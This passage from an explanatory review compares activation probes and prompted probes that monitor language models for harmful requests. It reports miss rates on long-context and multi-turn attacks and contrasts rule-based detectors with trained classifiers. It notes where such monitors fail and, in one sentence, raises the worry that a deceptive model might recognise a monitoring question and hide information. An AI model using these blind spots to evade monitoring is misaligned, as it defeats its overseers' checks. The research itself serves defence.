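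They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none with a long context. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The table includes an attention probe with additional training on long prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to classify each prompt directly:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign security requests flagged |
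|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Changing how the probe combined tokens solved most of the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

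However, the long prompts test only whether a probe can find a compound whose parts are already close together, because each attack is a complete harmful request that the researchers inserted into a large body of code. The multi-turn conversations are a harder test because the malicious purpose becomes clear only over several messages. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks and flagged 11% of benign conversations that developed in a similar way. Its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

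The grade of compound these probes can detect depends on how they combine heads. In the earlier example, the novelist wants a fictional poisoning scene and a real cake recipe, and the poisoner wants the reverse. A MultiMax head for "harmful" and another for "real" each find a token with strength 1 in both texts, so their sum is 2 both times and shows only that the two concepts co-occur. A single head for "harmful and real at this token" can tell the users apart, and training can produce either solution. Similarly, the ten-token window can't connect a threat in one message to its target in another unless the model has already brought information about both into nearby activations.

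A probe for a new kind of misuse needs new labelled data, preferably including benign requests that resemble the misuse. In this study, security experts selected and labelled both the short attacks and the benign security requests. Once trained, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as asking a language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. This gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

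### Asking the model and reading its activations

Prompted probing tries to get the model, rather than the probe, to assemble a compound concept. The monitor adds a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and a linear probe reads the activation at the end of the question. The model can use attention to compare distant tokens, match their identifiers and bring the result to one place. The probe could then read a role even when no fixed direction in the original activations represents it.

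In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested the method on a version of GPT-4o. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, along with sets of factual answers and film reviews. Adding the question improved linear probes most when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, several kinds of probe did better than the model's own yes-or-no answer, especially at detecting false answers to factual questions. Prompted probes trained on English passages also worked comparatively well on other languages.

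Checking a conversation for several compounds takes less computation if the questions come after the conversation. Suppose an operator checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten compounds, using a 30-token question for each. If the questions come first, the model has to process the conversation ten times, or about 20,000 tokens. If they come after it, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, about 2,300 tokens in all. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end was almost as effective.

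#### Which part of the instruction helps

Their result left open whether the probe improves because the model judges the named category. David and Fomin (2026) separated the possible causes in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added instructions, all of similar length, to requests from 13 collections and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. One instruction was to classify the input as malicious or benign. Another was to classify it as A or B, without any explanation of what the letters meant. Others contained an unrelated fact or told the model to read carefully.

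The table gives averages over the nine collections that contained malicious requests. The last three columns are detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs:

| Model | AUROC gain, A/B | AUROC gain, malicious/benign | Detected, no instruction | Detected, A/B | Detected, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.038 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.012 | 0.006 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
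| Gemma-4-12B | 0.027 | 0.032 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

For ranking, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, so the gain comes largely from asking the model to classify something rather than from the model applying the stated criterion. Naming the criterion mattered more at the strict threshold, particularly in Llama, where the meaningless labels made detection worse. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of this difference because detection rates at such a threshold vary a lot.

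The Gemma activations suggest how the instruction helps. Adding a classification instruction raised the average cosine between different collections' benign-to-malicious directions from 0.18, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.90. Gemma thus represented each collection's attacks more or less separately until the added text gave them a common direction. Adding an unrelated fact instead of the instruction still produced much of the improvement in transfer between collections. In Llama and Qwen, the directions were already well aligned and changed little.

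These findings weaken the case that prompted probing works by making the model judge the compound, but safety training has probably made the distinction between malicious and benign requests prominent in all three models. Almost any classification prompt might then bring it out. There is no such reason to expect the models to separate "the model deceives the user" from "the user deceives the model", so naming the compound could be essential there. Researchers could test this by adding role questions to Dawlah and colleagues' paired sentences and checking whether a probe transfers to new people.

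Each new compound concept needs its own question and probe, though an operator with no labelled examples can start with the model's own answer to the question. David and Fomin add only 29 tokens after the user's message, reuse the computation the model has already done, and then discard the added tokens so they don't affect the reply. Tillman and Mossing worry that a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide the relevant information, whereas a probe that adds no text gives the model no question to recognise.

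### Assembling parts or training on the whole

The four designs compare as follows:

| Monitor | Compounds it can read | What a new compound requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Co-occurrence within the window; roles only if an element includes them | A rule, and about 300 short texts for each missing element |
| Products of averaged activations | Conjunction when there is one item; otherwise co-occurrence | Labelled examples of the compound and a new probe |
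| Position-weighted probe | Conjunction, if the parts meet at one token or in one window | Labelled examples, including benign requests that look similar |
| Prompted probe | Potentially roles as well, but researchers have tested only single categories | A question, some labelled examples and extra computation for each text |

Combining detectors for the parts of a compound worked better than training one classifier on the whole category when the rule included a feature that the training data didn't isolate. GAVEL's phishing rule matches only if the model is creating content that asks for something, whereas a classifier trained only on phishing conversations could rely on their general subject. A rule also has an advantage when a compound is so rare that nobody has examples of it.

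Training a classifier on whole conversations worked better than GAVEL's rules on tax scams and database attacks. A rule that joins parts with AND misses a case whenever any required part goes undetected. If two detectors each catch 93% of cases and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both catches 86%, which is about GAVEL's detection rate on tax scams. A classifier trained on whole conversations can make up for a weak signal from one part with a strong signal from another, or use evidence that the rule leaves out.

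It is unclear whether rules would still outperform a classifier on phishing and elections if the classifier were also trained on related benign conversations. Researchers could test this by training on some of Rozenfeld and colleagues' 500 such conversations per category and testing on the rest.
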